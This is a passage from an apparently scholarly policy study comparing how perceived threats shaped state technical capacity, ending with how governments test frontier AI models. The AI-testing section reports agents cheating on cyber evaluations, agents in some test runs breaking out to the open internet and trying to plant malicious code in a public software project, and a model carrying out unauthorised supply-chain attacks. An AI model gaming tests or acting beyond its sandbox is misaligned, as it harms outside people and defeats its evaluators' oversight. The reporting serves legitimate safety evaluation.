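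Tsai announced Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs in May 2020. According to the ministry's *History*, the legislature took 19 months to pass the necessary law, and the ministry took another eight to open. It opened on 27 August 2022, about three weeks after China held huge military exercises around the island. The exercises did not cause the ministry's creation, because the law had passed the previous December.

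The law, *數位發展部組織法* (Office of the President, Taiwan, 2022), first covers developing digital industries, including cybersecurity, and then coordinating government policy. It gives the ministry one agency to promote the digital industry and another for cybersecurity, which runs drills and audits. The government also created a separate institute that could hire from the private sector more freely than the civil service could, and Tang said at the opening that a "diploma is not an issue", according to DIGI+ Taiwan's *Taiwan inaugurates digital ministry to boost digital resilience*.

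Tang preferred to build examples that other agencies could choose to copy. The Diplomat's *Hopes and Concerns for Taiwan's New Ministry of Digital Affairs* (2022) predicted that coordinating the rest of government would be the hardest test of this approach.

Taiwan's delay in creating the ministry shows that grave danger does not fix divided responsibilities. China's claim to Taiwan gave nobody a reason to agree on whether the planning council should give up its staff. The delay does not prove that Taiwan lacked capacity, because a government can have skilled people without putting them all in one ministry.

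### South Korea as a check

South Korea is in more danger than Singapore and came first in the 2026 edition of the UN survey of digital government. This seems to support the threat explanation, as does part of the country's history. In January 1968 North Korean commandos tried to kill President Park Chung-hee in Seoul. Later that year the government gave every citizen a registration number, largely to help it find spies, and digital services still use those numbers to identify people.

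Digital government came much later. It expanded around 2001, after a financial crisis had pushed the country to invest in broadband and while relations with the North were unusually good. The first national cybersecurity centre opened in 2004, a year after a computer worm had knocked much of the country offline. A military cyber command followed in 2010, after attacks that South Korea blamed on the North. This is roughly the pattern one would expect from the cross-country statistics, since the civilian centre followed an accident and the military command followed attacks attributed to an enemy.

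High danger has not made South Korea's systems especially resilient either. In September 2025 a fire at a government data centre in Daejeon took more than 600 systems offline and destroyed a shared drive of officials' files that had no outside backup. Seoul has been within range of North Korean artillery for decades, which might have been expected to prompt planning for the loss of a building. Estonia has not been shelled since independence, but it keeps copies of its records in Luxembourg.

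### Amount, kind or neither

| | Danger | When it was sharpest | Main technical bodies | Strongest capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Israel** | Frequent wars, but less risk of invasion since 1979 | 1948–73 | Chief scientists after 1968; Talpiot, 1979; single cyber agency, 2017 | Defending, and inventing weapons |
| **Singapore** | Much larger neighbours, but no war | 1963–71 | Computer board, 1981; cyber agency, 2015; GovTech, 2016 | Using technology, and copying good policies quickly |
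| **Taiwan** | A far stronger state claims its territory | 1949–58, and again since the mid-1990s | ITRI, 1973; cyber taskforce, 2001; digital ministry, 2022 | Making hardware |

Danger does not predict the amount of capacity in these three states. If it did, Singapore would come last, but it is a tier above Israel in the ITU's cybersecurity index, and its digital government is among the best in the world. The indices are crude, but the timing does not fit the prediction either, because most of Singapore's technical bodies appeared long after its most dangerous years.

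The reasons people gave at the time for Israel's chief scientists, Singapore's computer board and Taiwan's digital ministry were mostly economic or administrative. A defender of the threat explanation could reply that capacity takes decades to build, so an agency of 2015 may owe something to the fears of 1965, and some capacity surely does. But if the delay can be that long, almost any agency in a country with a frightening past would count as support for the explanation, so the reasons given at the time are a better guide.

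Another possible defence is that a country needs some danger to build capacity, but more danger does not add to it. This would fit all three states and South Korea, but not Ireland or Portugal, which do well in digital government without any comparable enemy.

Danger predicts the kind of capacity a state builds better than the amount, though only roughly. States usually responded to a specific attack or shock, such as the French embargo, the 1973 war or the hacking of 1999, by developing weapons, intelligence or network defence. Otherwise, countries under pressure built on what they already had. Ku (2026), in *State Capacity and Strategic Feasibility under Algorithmic Geopolitics*, similarly finds that Taiwan copes with technological dependence through production, Singapore through governance and Estonia through institutions.

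Of all these bodies, the cyber agencies come closest to being able to govern emerging technology, since they can audit organisations and tell them to fix weaknesses. But they check only whether an organisation is safe from attackers. None of the shocks in these countries' histories led a government to create a body that checks whether a company's products are safe for the people who use them.

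## The United States, China and India: whether large states are complacent

If external threats make small states more capable, large states that feel safe should be prone to complacency. The United States has an ocean on each side and no strong enemy on its borders, so its leaders might let technical skill in government decay until they perceive a threat. Griffith's comparison gives this idea some support, because the United States had little practice at involving citizens and companies in its defence, though it still ranked among the leading states.

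The claim that large states are complacent wrongly equates size with safety. India is enormous but has fought wars with two neighbours that now have nuclear weapons. China's leaders have felt threatened in some decades and fairly safe in others. The United States is the easiest case to test, because perceived threat rose suddenly there on a known date.

### The year after Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. A rocket that could launch a satellite might also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate majority leader, remembered the shock of realising that another country might overtake the United States in technology, according to DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise*. Four months later, on 7 February 1958, the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) to fund ambitious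 military research.

The space agency took longer because it needed a law. NASA's *60 years ago* recounts that a subcommittee under Johnson heard 73 expert witnesses in six weeks, and that President Eisenhower was unenthusiastic about the idea at first. NASA opened on 1 October 1958, three days short of a year after Sputnik. A month earlier, Eisenhower had signed the National Defense Education Act, which put federal money into student loans and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages.

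Many supporters of the education act had wanted something like it long before Sputnik. Carl Elliott, its author in the House, had entered Congress in 1948 hoping to create scholarships, according to WHYY's *Why Sputnik’s signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*. The Senate had resisted federal aid to education for decades. On the day Sputnik first orbited, a committee clerk named Stewart McClure sent his chairman a memo about it, according to the U.S. Senate's *Sputnik Spurs Passage of the National Defense Education Act*. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center records that McClure suggested presenting an education bill as a defence measure so that it would pass. Fear helped a stalled bill pass Congress, much as the poisonings of 1937 had helped drug legislation pass.

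The fear also exceeded the danger. Johnson's hearings were about a "missile gap" between the two countries, which later turned out to be in America's favour. A large and fairly safe state created three major programmes within a year because its leaders believed they were losing, which supports the explanation based on perceived threat.

Those programmes mostly built the capacity to use technology and to defend. The main exception was the President's Science Advisory Committee, which Eisenhower set up in November 1957 to advise on a response to the Soviet launches. In 1963 the committee reported on the dangers of pesticides and called for tighter controls. A committee created out of fear of Soviet rockets had helped the government judge a hazard at home, and this is probably the best American evidence that external threat can strengthen the capacity to govern. But the committee depended on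 the president's goodwill, and Richard Nixon abolished it in 1973 after some members had opposed his plans for a supersonic airliner.

### Congress gets its own experts

By the 1960s members of Congress were voting on huge science programmes that few of them understood. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often took advice from the scientists who would spend the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. In 1972 Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study the likely benefits and harms of new technologies.

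Foreign danger had little to do with the creation of the Office of Technology Assessment. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited*, traces the idea of technology assessment to worries about environmental damage, but concludes that Congress created the office mainly to get advice independent of the president. Nixon signed the law in October 1972, five months after signing arms control agreements in Moscow. Relations with the Soviet Union were better than they had been for years.

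Industry suspected that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) would really be a regulator, and critics called the idea "technology arrestment". Emilio Daddario, the congressman who proposed it, replied that the office would only supply information. The law barred OTA from running laboratories, and after its first assessment it stopped recommending policies. It could evaluate technology but had no authority over anyone who made it.

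A study usually began with a request from a committee chair. The staff consulted outside specialists, hired contractors for the technical work, rewrote the results in language lawmakers could use, and set out the likely consequences of each option. In the 1980s, for example, power companies warned that competition would cause the electricity system to collapse. OTA concluded that competition was technically workable if the government introduced it carefully, as Peter Blair, a former assistant director, recalls in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*.

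The office was small. It started in 1974 with 42 staff and a $2 million budget, and for most of its existence it had 120 to 145 employees. Its budget reached $21.3 million in 1995. Over two decades it produced about 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers and case studies.

### Why the office closed in 1995

Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising to shrink government, and they started with Congress's own budget. Critics argued that OTA duplicated the work of other bodies and that its studies, which took 18 months to two years, often arrived after the vote. The office closed at the end of September 1995. Its staff rushed out 60 to 65 reports that year instead of the usual 50 or so (Leary, 1995, *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*).

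Blair thinks the office was abolished mainly because it had too few supporters. John Gibbons, who had run OTA for 14 years, told Leary, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." The office worked for committee chairs, and after the election a third of the members were new and many had never heard of it. Abolishing it was also good publicity, because Republicans could claim to have eliminated a whole agency while cutting only about 1 per cent of the legislative budget.

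Some Republicans also thought OTA was biased. In 1984 it published a paper in which Ash Carter, later the secretary of defence, doubted that President Reagan's planned shield against Soviet missiles would work. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the plan. Gibbons asked three analysts to review the paper, and they told him not to withdraw it. Blair does not believe the quarrel decided the office's fate, but it shows how a foreign threat can make honest evaluation of a defence against that threat unwelcome.

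The end of the Cold War does not explain OTA's closure well, even though the Soviet Union had broken up less than four years earlier. If Congress had lost interest as the danger passed, OTA's budget should have shrunk gradually. After inflation, it peaked in 1992 and was only about 5 per cent lower in 1995. Then the majority in Congress changed and OTA's funding ended. There were also still threats to study, since one of the studies the staff could not finish was about protecting the country from terrorists and small states with weapons of mass destruction.

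Party politics and the search for savings explain why this office closed and why it closed in that year. The end of the Cold War was background at most. The Soviet collapse may well have allowed voters to care more about the size of government, but that would explain almost any cut Congress made in the 1990s equally well.

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office simply by funding it. Instead it asked its auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to try technology assessment. The trial began soon after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, and senators chose border control as its first subject. Fear seems to have helped only a little, since GAO produced just 16 assessments from 2002 to 2019. GAO then created a larger science unit. Gene Dodaro, who headed GAO at the time, said it had tripled its science and technology capacity since 2019,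 according to MeriTalk.

### China's insecurity and ambition

Aum and Wang (2024), in *Insecurity and Ambition*, used China to test a modified version of Taylor's theory of creative insecurity. They hypothesized that China would try harder to innovate when it faced greater threats from abroad than at home. They measured its effort by its innovation policies and its R&D intensity (research and development spending as a share of national income). Taylor had counted patents, which are the results of innovation and may take years to appear. Georgia Tech's *What Drives China's Innovation Efforts in the Science and Technology Fields* explains that policies and budgets more directly reflect what leaders decide when they feel threatened.

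The results gave the hypothesis some support, but China also raised its R&D intensity when external threats decreased and the country was stable at home. Aum and Wang therefore proposed that a government may also innovate to gain power and influence abroad, a motive they call creative ambition. Aum's example is a programme that China launched in 2010 for 20 emerging industries, including biotechnology, where no foreign company was yet firmly in the lead.

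Ambition is a believable motive, but adding it makes the theory much harder to refute, because ambition can explain any rise in effort that danger does not. Testing the theory therefore requires signs that distinguish the two motives. A frightened government might concentrate on replacing imports that an enemy could cut off, as China did in a 2022 directive that set a 2027 deadline for ending dependence on Western information technology. An ambitious government might put more effort into fields where it had no imports to replace. Real policies often do both, and ITIF's *A Policymaker’s Guide to China’s Technology Security Strategy* (2025) interprets China's policy as both defensive and ambitious.

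China's R&D intensity also rose in most years, from about 0.6 per cent of GDP in the mid-1990s to about 2.4 per cent in 2020. Such a steady rise provides little evidence about the effect of external threats, which come and go. Growing wealth and a larger supply of engineers would produce a similar rise.

The balance between external and internal threats is also hard to judge. In Xi Jinping's security doctrine, the most dangerous threats are internal, according to *The Rise of the Chinese Techno-Security State and its Strategic Implications*. Taylor's theory would then predict less innovation, but a government that worries about threats from its own people has an obvious use for surveillance technology such as cameras, databases and AI.

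An earlier episode suggests another motive, the fear of being left behind. By the mid-1980s Chinese leaders no longer thought they were in danger of a major war, according to the China Leadership Monitor. Yet in March 1986 four senior scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful leader, urging him to respond to other countries' high-technology programmes, above all Reagan's missile shield. The government soon launched a large research effort known as the 863 Program.

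### India and its two armed rivals

India is evidence against the view that large states neglect technology because they are safe. China defeated India in a border war in 1962, and a clash between their troops in 2020 killed 20 Indian soldiers. India has also fought several wars with Pakistan, and the two fought again for four days in May 2025. If external threat were enough to make a government technically capable, India's should be among the most capable in the world.

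In August 2023 India became the fourth country to land a spacecraft softly on the Moon, and the first to do so near the south pole. The physicist Vikram Sarabhai had started the space programme in the 1960s mainly to help with weather forecasting, communications and education. Foreign pressure came in the early 1990s, when the United States persuaded Russia not to give India the technology for a powerful rocket engine. India spent two decades developing its own. Like the French embargo on Israel, the denial pushed the country towards self-reliance in one technology.

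India's digital identity system, Aadhaar, is a neater test because a security scheme came first. After India fought Pakistan in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, an official review recommended identity cards for people in border villages. This led to a pilot project that never expanded nationwide. Aadhaar began in 2009 under Nandan Nilekani, a software executive, and its main purpose was to get welfare to the right people. Each resident who enrols receives a 12-digit number linked to fingerprints and iris scans. When a family collects subsidised grain, the shop can send a number and a fingerprint to the central database, which checks whether they match. More than 1.3 billion people have enrolled.

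The payments system, UPI, also had a civilian purpose. It lets people move money instantly between accounts at different banks, usually by phone. A company owned by the banks launched it in 2016 with the central bank's support, and by August 2025 it was handling about 20 billion payments a month. India thus built most of its impressive capacity to use technology through efforts to reduce poverty and modernise banking.

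India's capacity to govern technology is much weaker. Aadhaar had been collecting fingerprints for more than a decade before Parliament passed a general data protection law in 2023, and the detailed rules appeared only in November 2025. In 2012 a parliamentary committee found that the drug regulator had filled only 124 of its 327 approved posts and had for decades put helping the drug industry ahead of protecting consumers.

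In 2025 a cough syrup from a factory in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu killed more than 20 children. It contained large amounts of diethylene glycol, the solvent in the American elixir of 1937. The failure came from weak inspection and from a system in which state governments license most drug factories. It had little to do with emerging technology, since the test for this poison is old and well known.

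Taylor could answer that India's domestic tensions outweigh its foreign threats, which would fit its spending of less than 1 per cent of national income on research and development. But India enrolled over a billion people in Aadhaar despite those tensions. Its drug and data regulators lacked staff, independence and an early legal mandate, and the threat from two hostile neighbours gave politicians little reason to provide them.

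### What size changes

Large states can buy expertise more easily because many of its costs are fixed. Suppose a team of 200 specialists in testing AI costs $60 million a year. That is roughly 0.001 per cent of the American government's revenue but about 0.3 per cent of Estonia's state budget. A large state is also more likely to have leading companies on its territory, where officials can question managers, demand documents and impose penalties, but those companies also lobby the government and hire its best staff.

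Large states also tend to have more agencies, factions and veto points, where one person or body can stop a decision. If a reform needs three bodies to agree, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing, it passes about 73 per cent of the time. With ten bodies, the chance falls to about 35 per cent.

But having many agencies can be an advantage when each is free to act alone. If each agency independently has a one in five chance of noticing a danger and acting on it, the chance that at least one acts is 36 per cent with two agencies and 89 per cent with ten. Real agencies copy and consult one another, so these figures exaggerate the effect of adding agencies, but more agencies probably still raise the chance that one acts.

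The US Defense Department created ARPA on its own in four months, whereas NASA needed Congress and took a year. The law creating OTA passed nine years after the first similar bill, and a single budget decision later closed the office. Size therefore makes it easier to pay for experts but harder to agree on one body with the power to act on their findings, whether or not the country feels safe.

### Falling behind and being harmed

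"Complacent" describes what leaders believe, and it is hard to argue that American leaders feel safe today. Chatterji and Murray (2025), in *How Geopolitics is Changing the Economics of Innovation*, trace American concern about Chinese technology from an industrial policy that China announced around 2006, through the dispute over the telecoms company Huawei, to the 2017 National Security Strategy, which declared that "economic security is national security". Quaggin (2026), in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*, reported that two senior Republicans were warning in June 2026 about China as the "supervillain" of the AI contest. Democrats share much of the worry. Some of the warnings may be exaggerated, but they have come from both parties for a decade.

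In the United States, civilian technical capacity has not risen with fear of China. Nearly 378,000 federal employees left in 2025 and about 127,000 joined, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). The Washington Times (2026), citing another GAO audit, reported that the tax agency's chief technology officer suspended 10 of 11 projects after half the team left, and that the agency's research unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI. GAO plans to have 10.2 per cent fewer staff in 2027 than at the end of 2024, according to its budget request. These cuts came from a campaign to shrink the government, as OTA's closure had. Fear of China may still have strengthened military and intelligence agencies, which would match the pattern in the cross-country statistics.

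In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on publicly downloadable Chinese AI models. They found that American businesses already use these models widely but that much of this use is hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Leaders can be alarmed about a technology and still lack basic information about where it is being used.

Part of the explanation is that concern about AI covers two different worries. One is that a rival will get ahead. The usual remedies are research money, faster construction and limits on what the rival can buy. Oversight can then look like a handicap. *Trump sees the China threat* (Babin, 2026), an opinion article by a Republican congressman, presents AI as a race that depends on smart policy, "not government control".

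The other worry is about what the technology may do, whoever builds it. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, argued in November 2026 that the Chinese Communist Party does not want rogue AI agents hacking its water systems any more than Americans do (Robles and DiMolfetta, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*, 2026). This worry leads towards testing and even talks with the rival. The two worries can support each other. At a Senate hearing in June 2026, lawmakers from both parties argued that the United States could lose its lead unless it strengthened safeguards (IANS, *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing*, 2026).

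The older institutions divide in much the same way. Sputnik made Americans afraid of falling behind, and they built ARPA and NASA. OTA grew partly out of worry about technology's effects on the environment and partly out of Congress's distrust of the president. An index that counted alarmed speeches about foreign technology would record the fear of falling behind but miss most of the worry about technology itself. A rough test for telling the two apart is whether the worry would remain if the rival disappeared. If China gave up AI, the case for winning a race against it would collapse, but an American water company would still need protection from a rogue agent built in California.

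## Which governments can test frontier AI today

To judge the risks of an AI model, a government has to find out what the model can do, and few governments are able to. Britain opened an official testing institute in November 2023, and later changed "safety" in its name to "security". The United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and others followed, some also using the name "safety institute". These institutes vary in skill and in whether they get access to models before public release, and hardly any can make a developer act on their findings.

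On the public record, the British and American governments are well ahead of those of Taiwan, Israel, South Korea and Estonia in testing frontier AI. If external threat built this capacity, we would expect those four to be the best testers.

### What a test needs

Anyone can pay to use a released model, but the public version has filters that block many dangerous requests. Officials also need to know what the model could do if someone got around those filters, so they need the developer to switch them off. Britain's AI Security Institute had this access in July 2026, when it tested seven models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. Its *Incident Report* (2026) explains that, as a "trusted testing partner", the institute could disable the filters meant to prevent misuse in cyberattacks.

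When testers have access to a model before deployment, the developer can fix a weakness they report, or hold the model back, before millions of people are using it.

Testers then need specialists to design the tasks. On a cyber range, an AI agent receives a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works towards it alone over many steps. Specialists must build the network, check that the intended route works and read the record of what the agent did. A high score can mislead because the agent may have taken a shortcut. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

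Low scores are harder to interpret. If a model can carry out an attack in 5 per cent of attempts, ten attempts will all fail about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and a tester who stops there may report that the model lacks the ability. With a hundred attempts, the chance that all of them fail drops to about 0.6 per cent. A hundred attempts is also the more realistic test, because an attacker with money would keep trying. The British institute has also found that giving agents more computing power changes how capable they appear and how fast the frontier seems to move.

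Computing power therefore matters even to a body that trains no models. Britain's AI Security Institute says it has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

Testers also need secure premises, both to protect the developer's secrets and to contain the agents. In the July 2026 tests, agents in 10 of 122 runs used the open internet to act against real people and organisations, including an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. The AI Security Institute disclosed this in August, paused its riskiest cyber tests, and could resume most of its work by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

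All of this only produces knowledge, and oversight also takes the authority to act on it.

### From an offer of access to a published report

One evaluation from 2024 shows how governments went from agreements to access, although the model is now very old. At the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing. Anthropic also signed an agreement with the American institute in August 2024. When an upgraded version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model was almost ready, Anthropic gave the British and American institutes temporary access to it.

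The two teams tested the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and tried to get past its safeguards. They also gave older models comparable tasks so they could compare the scores. If a new model solves a third of a set of hacking problems, officials want to know whether last year's best model solved a tenth of them or nearly as many.

Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024, four weeks before the institutes published their joint report on 19 November. The institutes had got around the built-in safeguards they tested in most cases, using methods that were already public. No British or American law required Anthropic to wait for the report or to change the model because of it.

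In return, the companies get free, expert criticism from official testers, who can use secret intelligence about what attackers are trying to do. A private testing firm would not have that intelligence. The AI Security Institute argued in October 2024 that a state body also has special expertise in national security risks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-deployment tests.

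By 2026 the tests had become much harder. In the institute's evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the simulated multi-step attacks.

### Ten governments compared

The threat column in this table is a rough judgement, as in earlier comparisons. Dates in brackets show when a body opened, a rule took effect or a figure applied, and dashes mark gaps.

| | External threat | Testing body | Staff and budget | Access before release | Power over developers |
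|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Moderate, no invasion risk | AI Security Institute (2023) | 100+ technical staff, £66m a year (about 2025–26) | Voluntary; disrupted in autumn 2026 | None |
| United States | Low at home, a strong rival abroad | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (2023) | — | Voluntary, with first look at American models (2026) | Incident reports (announced 2026); state laws |
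| European Union | High in the east, low in the west | AI Office (2024) | 125+ staff, not all testers (2025) | No routine tests, but can demand access (2026) | Fines, restrictions, withdrawal (2026) |
| Japan | High | AI Safety Institute (2024) | About 30 staff (2025) | Voluntary | No penalties in its AI law (2025) |
| South Korea | High | AI Safety Institute (2024) | — | Voluntary | AI law with small fines (2026) |
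| Singapore | Low measured, high perceived | AI Safety Institute (2024) | S$50m for its parent centre (2022) | Voluntary | Mostly guidance |
| Israel | High | No dedicated institute (2025) | — | — | Separate regulators for each sector |
| Taiwan | High | AI Evaluation Center (2023) | — | — | AI Basic Act without penalties (2026) |
| Estonia | High | Relies on the EU's AI Office | — | Through the EU | Through the EU |
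| China | Moderate | Cyberspace Administration; a network of research institutes (2025) | — | Required for public chatbots (2023) | Can block a launch |

The British figures come from a page on the institute's website written under its previous director, so they may be slightly out of date. Some staff and budget figures are missing, so the table is not a precise ranking.

Even so, it fits the threat explanation badly. Five of the ten states are in high danger, and none has its own testing body comparable to Britain's or its own powers comparable to the EU's. Estonia shares in strong powers only because it belongs to the EU. Israel and Taiwan, which face some of the most serious threats in the world, have no established route to early access. An Israeli intelligence unit may test frontier models in secret, which would be useful for defence but would give no one the authority to question a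 developer.

Two other factors predict the results in the table better than perceived threat does. The United States has jurisdiction over the leading companies, and the EU has a market that those companies don't want to lose. Britain has less of both advantages, though it has many people with the relevant expertise.

Many of the other institutes look like imitations. An international network of these bodies formed in November 2024, a year after the Bletchley summit, and its founding members included Canada, Australia and Kenya, none of which has a neighbour likely to invade. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with similar bodies, often set up with British help. As with the science councils that UNESCO promoted, the existence of an institute is weak evidence of what it can do.

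Taiwan's AI Basic Act, which the legislature passed in December 2025, is more a plan than a system of oversight. It sets out principles such as transparency, privacy and accountability and puts the National Science and Technology Council in charge. The Ministry of Digital Affairs must develop a way to classify AI risks, and other ministries then write rules for their own fields. The act contains no fines and does not require foreign developers to submit models for testing. Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, which the digital ministry set up in 2023, checks language models and other AI products, but these checks do not amount to access to new American models before release.

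In 2024 Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI Safety Institute. Singapore had published AI Verify, a testing toolkit for companies, two years earlier. Much of its work concerns how AI products behave in practice, for example in a bank or in a language other than English. Here again, Singapore has found a role it can perform well without matching larger states.

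China has more authority over its own developers than any other government in the table. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Officials test the model with questions and can keep it off the market, a legal power that Britain lacks. But China uses the assessment largely to screen for political content, and a model that avoids forbidden subjects may still be able to help with a cyberattack.

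### Why Britain came first

When the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to lead the work that became the AI Security Institute, the responsible department employed one AI researcher. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024).

A senior political sponsor made Britain's testing of frontier AI possible. In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, a meeting that a junior official would have had trouble getting. The following month he announced that the three companies would give Britain early or priority access to their models. In October he published an official analysis of the risks of AI, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. He then hosted the summit at Bletchley Park, where he and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan,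 launched the AI Safety Institute.

Sunak's motives were partly economic. He wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation, and the progress report describes an AI industry worth £3.7 billion a year that employed over 50,000 people. The government did not want to risk slowing that industry by passing laws early, and an institute that studied the risks let it act without regulating. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* says that governments need to understand AI better before they can make effective policy, and that Britain should not be caught off guard by progress in AI.

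The government provided money early, announcing £100 million in April 2023 for the taskforce that later became the institute. It also committed £1.5 billion to computing power for government and academic research. The institute still could not match private laboratories' salaries, but it could offer far more than a normal research post in a ministry, including access to unreleased models and to the prime minister's office.

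The UK's AI Safety Institute could recruit from AI companies and universities in or near London. Google DeepMind has had its headquarters in the city since its founding in 2010, OpenAI and Anthropic both opened offices there in 2023, and Oxford and Cambridge are about an hour away. Geoffrey Irving, one of the institute's first research directors, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team, and Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield came from Oxford. By early 2024, the institute had two dozen researchers and partnerships with 22 organisations.

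Britain went from one researcher to more than 30 in under a year by hiring specialists whom universities and companies had been training long before the government asked for them. This supports the view that expertise takes about a decade to build.

The best argument for the threat explanation is that Britain's security agencies helped the institute from the start. Its advisory board included a deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and GCHQ's former chief AI officer later ran the institute. GCHQ grew out of wartime codebreaking, so past wars left Britain with an organisation that knew how to handle secrets and recruit mathematicians, a modest ratchet effect.

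The danger Sunak's government described in 2023 came mainly from AI itself. Its examples were criminals and terrorists using AI to build weapons or attack computers, and systems that people could no longer control. Nearly all of these dangers would still have been reasons to test models built in San Francisco and London if Russia and China had stopped developing AI that summer. The British case shows that a fairly safe state can build technical skill quickly when a leader wants it and the experts already exist. Other safe states might find this harder, since few have a company like DeepMind in the capital.

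The American government's later change of mind had a similar cause. The Trump administration had removed security reviews of AI that it considered too burdensome. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it began to reconsider when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding serious software flaws. The administration then arranged voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and considered making government review compulsory. Officials surely worried about foreign hackers using such a model, but an American company's announcement changed their minds.

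### The access dispute of September 2026

Britain's access depended on American companies and, as became clear in September 2026, on the American government too. Anthropic released its model Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, as Kelly reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). Some people in Britain feared that only the American government would review frontier models in future, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

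On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, as Stan recounts in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

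An American official gave Politico two reasons for making partners wait. The government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models, and it wanted to go first "because they're American companies". The official said this was already the policy for every new frontier model. The first reason makes some sense for a model that can find unknown flaws in software, because a few weeks' warning would let American agencies repair their networks. It doesn't explain why a close ally with its own networks to protect should wait, especially one whose tests might find problems the Americans had missed.

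Anthropic's announcement of Mythos 5.1 described it as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and promised to work with the American government to widen access quickly, including to international partners. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that the British institute would not get to test the September models. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it had lacked access to Anthropic's model. Neither company replied to Kelly, Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

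The request was part of a wider effort to control who received American models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the administration was already deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It also cites a Bloomberg report that the government had earlier stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

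On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had dropped the request, so American developers could again share models with Britain before release. A Reuters story in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), interpreted this as a softer attitude to international work on AI safety. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

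Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the two newspaper reports, but the interruption may have been longer, since Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by 9 September. Testing resumed, and by December the British institute had published results from a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

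The institute kept working in the meantime, and on 28 September it published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. But three of the month's most important models reportedly went on sale without a British test.

The dispute shows Britain's dependence on developers more than any lack of skill. On 25 September the country had the same experts, computers and money as a month earlier, but less capacity to govern. An institute can reduce this risk by working with several developers, and the British one has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. However, all four belong to American groups, so one request from Washington could in principle affect every agreement at once.

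Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that Britain would need new legislation to compel access. A law would help if a company were reluctant, but it would help less if the American government forbade the company to comply. The company would then have to break either British or American law, and its headquarters, staff and computers are mostly in America.

### Who can compel a developer

The EU has the strongest legal powers over frontier developers outside China. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models on the European market wherever their developers are based. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold the leading models passed some time ago. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

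The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents and access to a model for evaluation. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties began in August 2025, but the enforcement powers date only from August 2026, so nobody yet knows how firmly the Commission will use them.

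The act does not make developers wait for official tests before they release a model. The Commission may also find it hard to judge a developer's answers. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and people who promote AI in industry. That year it invited bids for about €9 million of outside help in evaluating dangerous abilities. Europe has acquired authority faster than expertise, which is roughly the reverse of Britain's problem.

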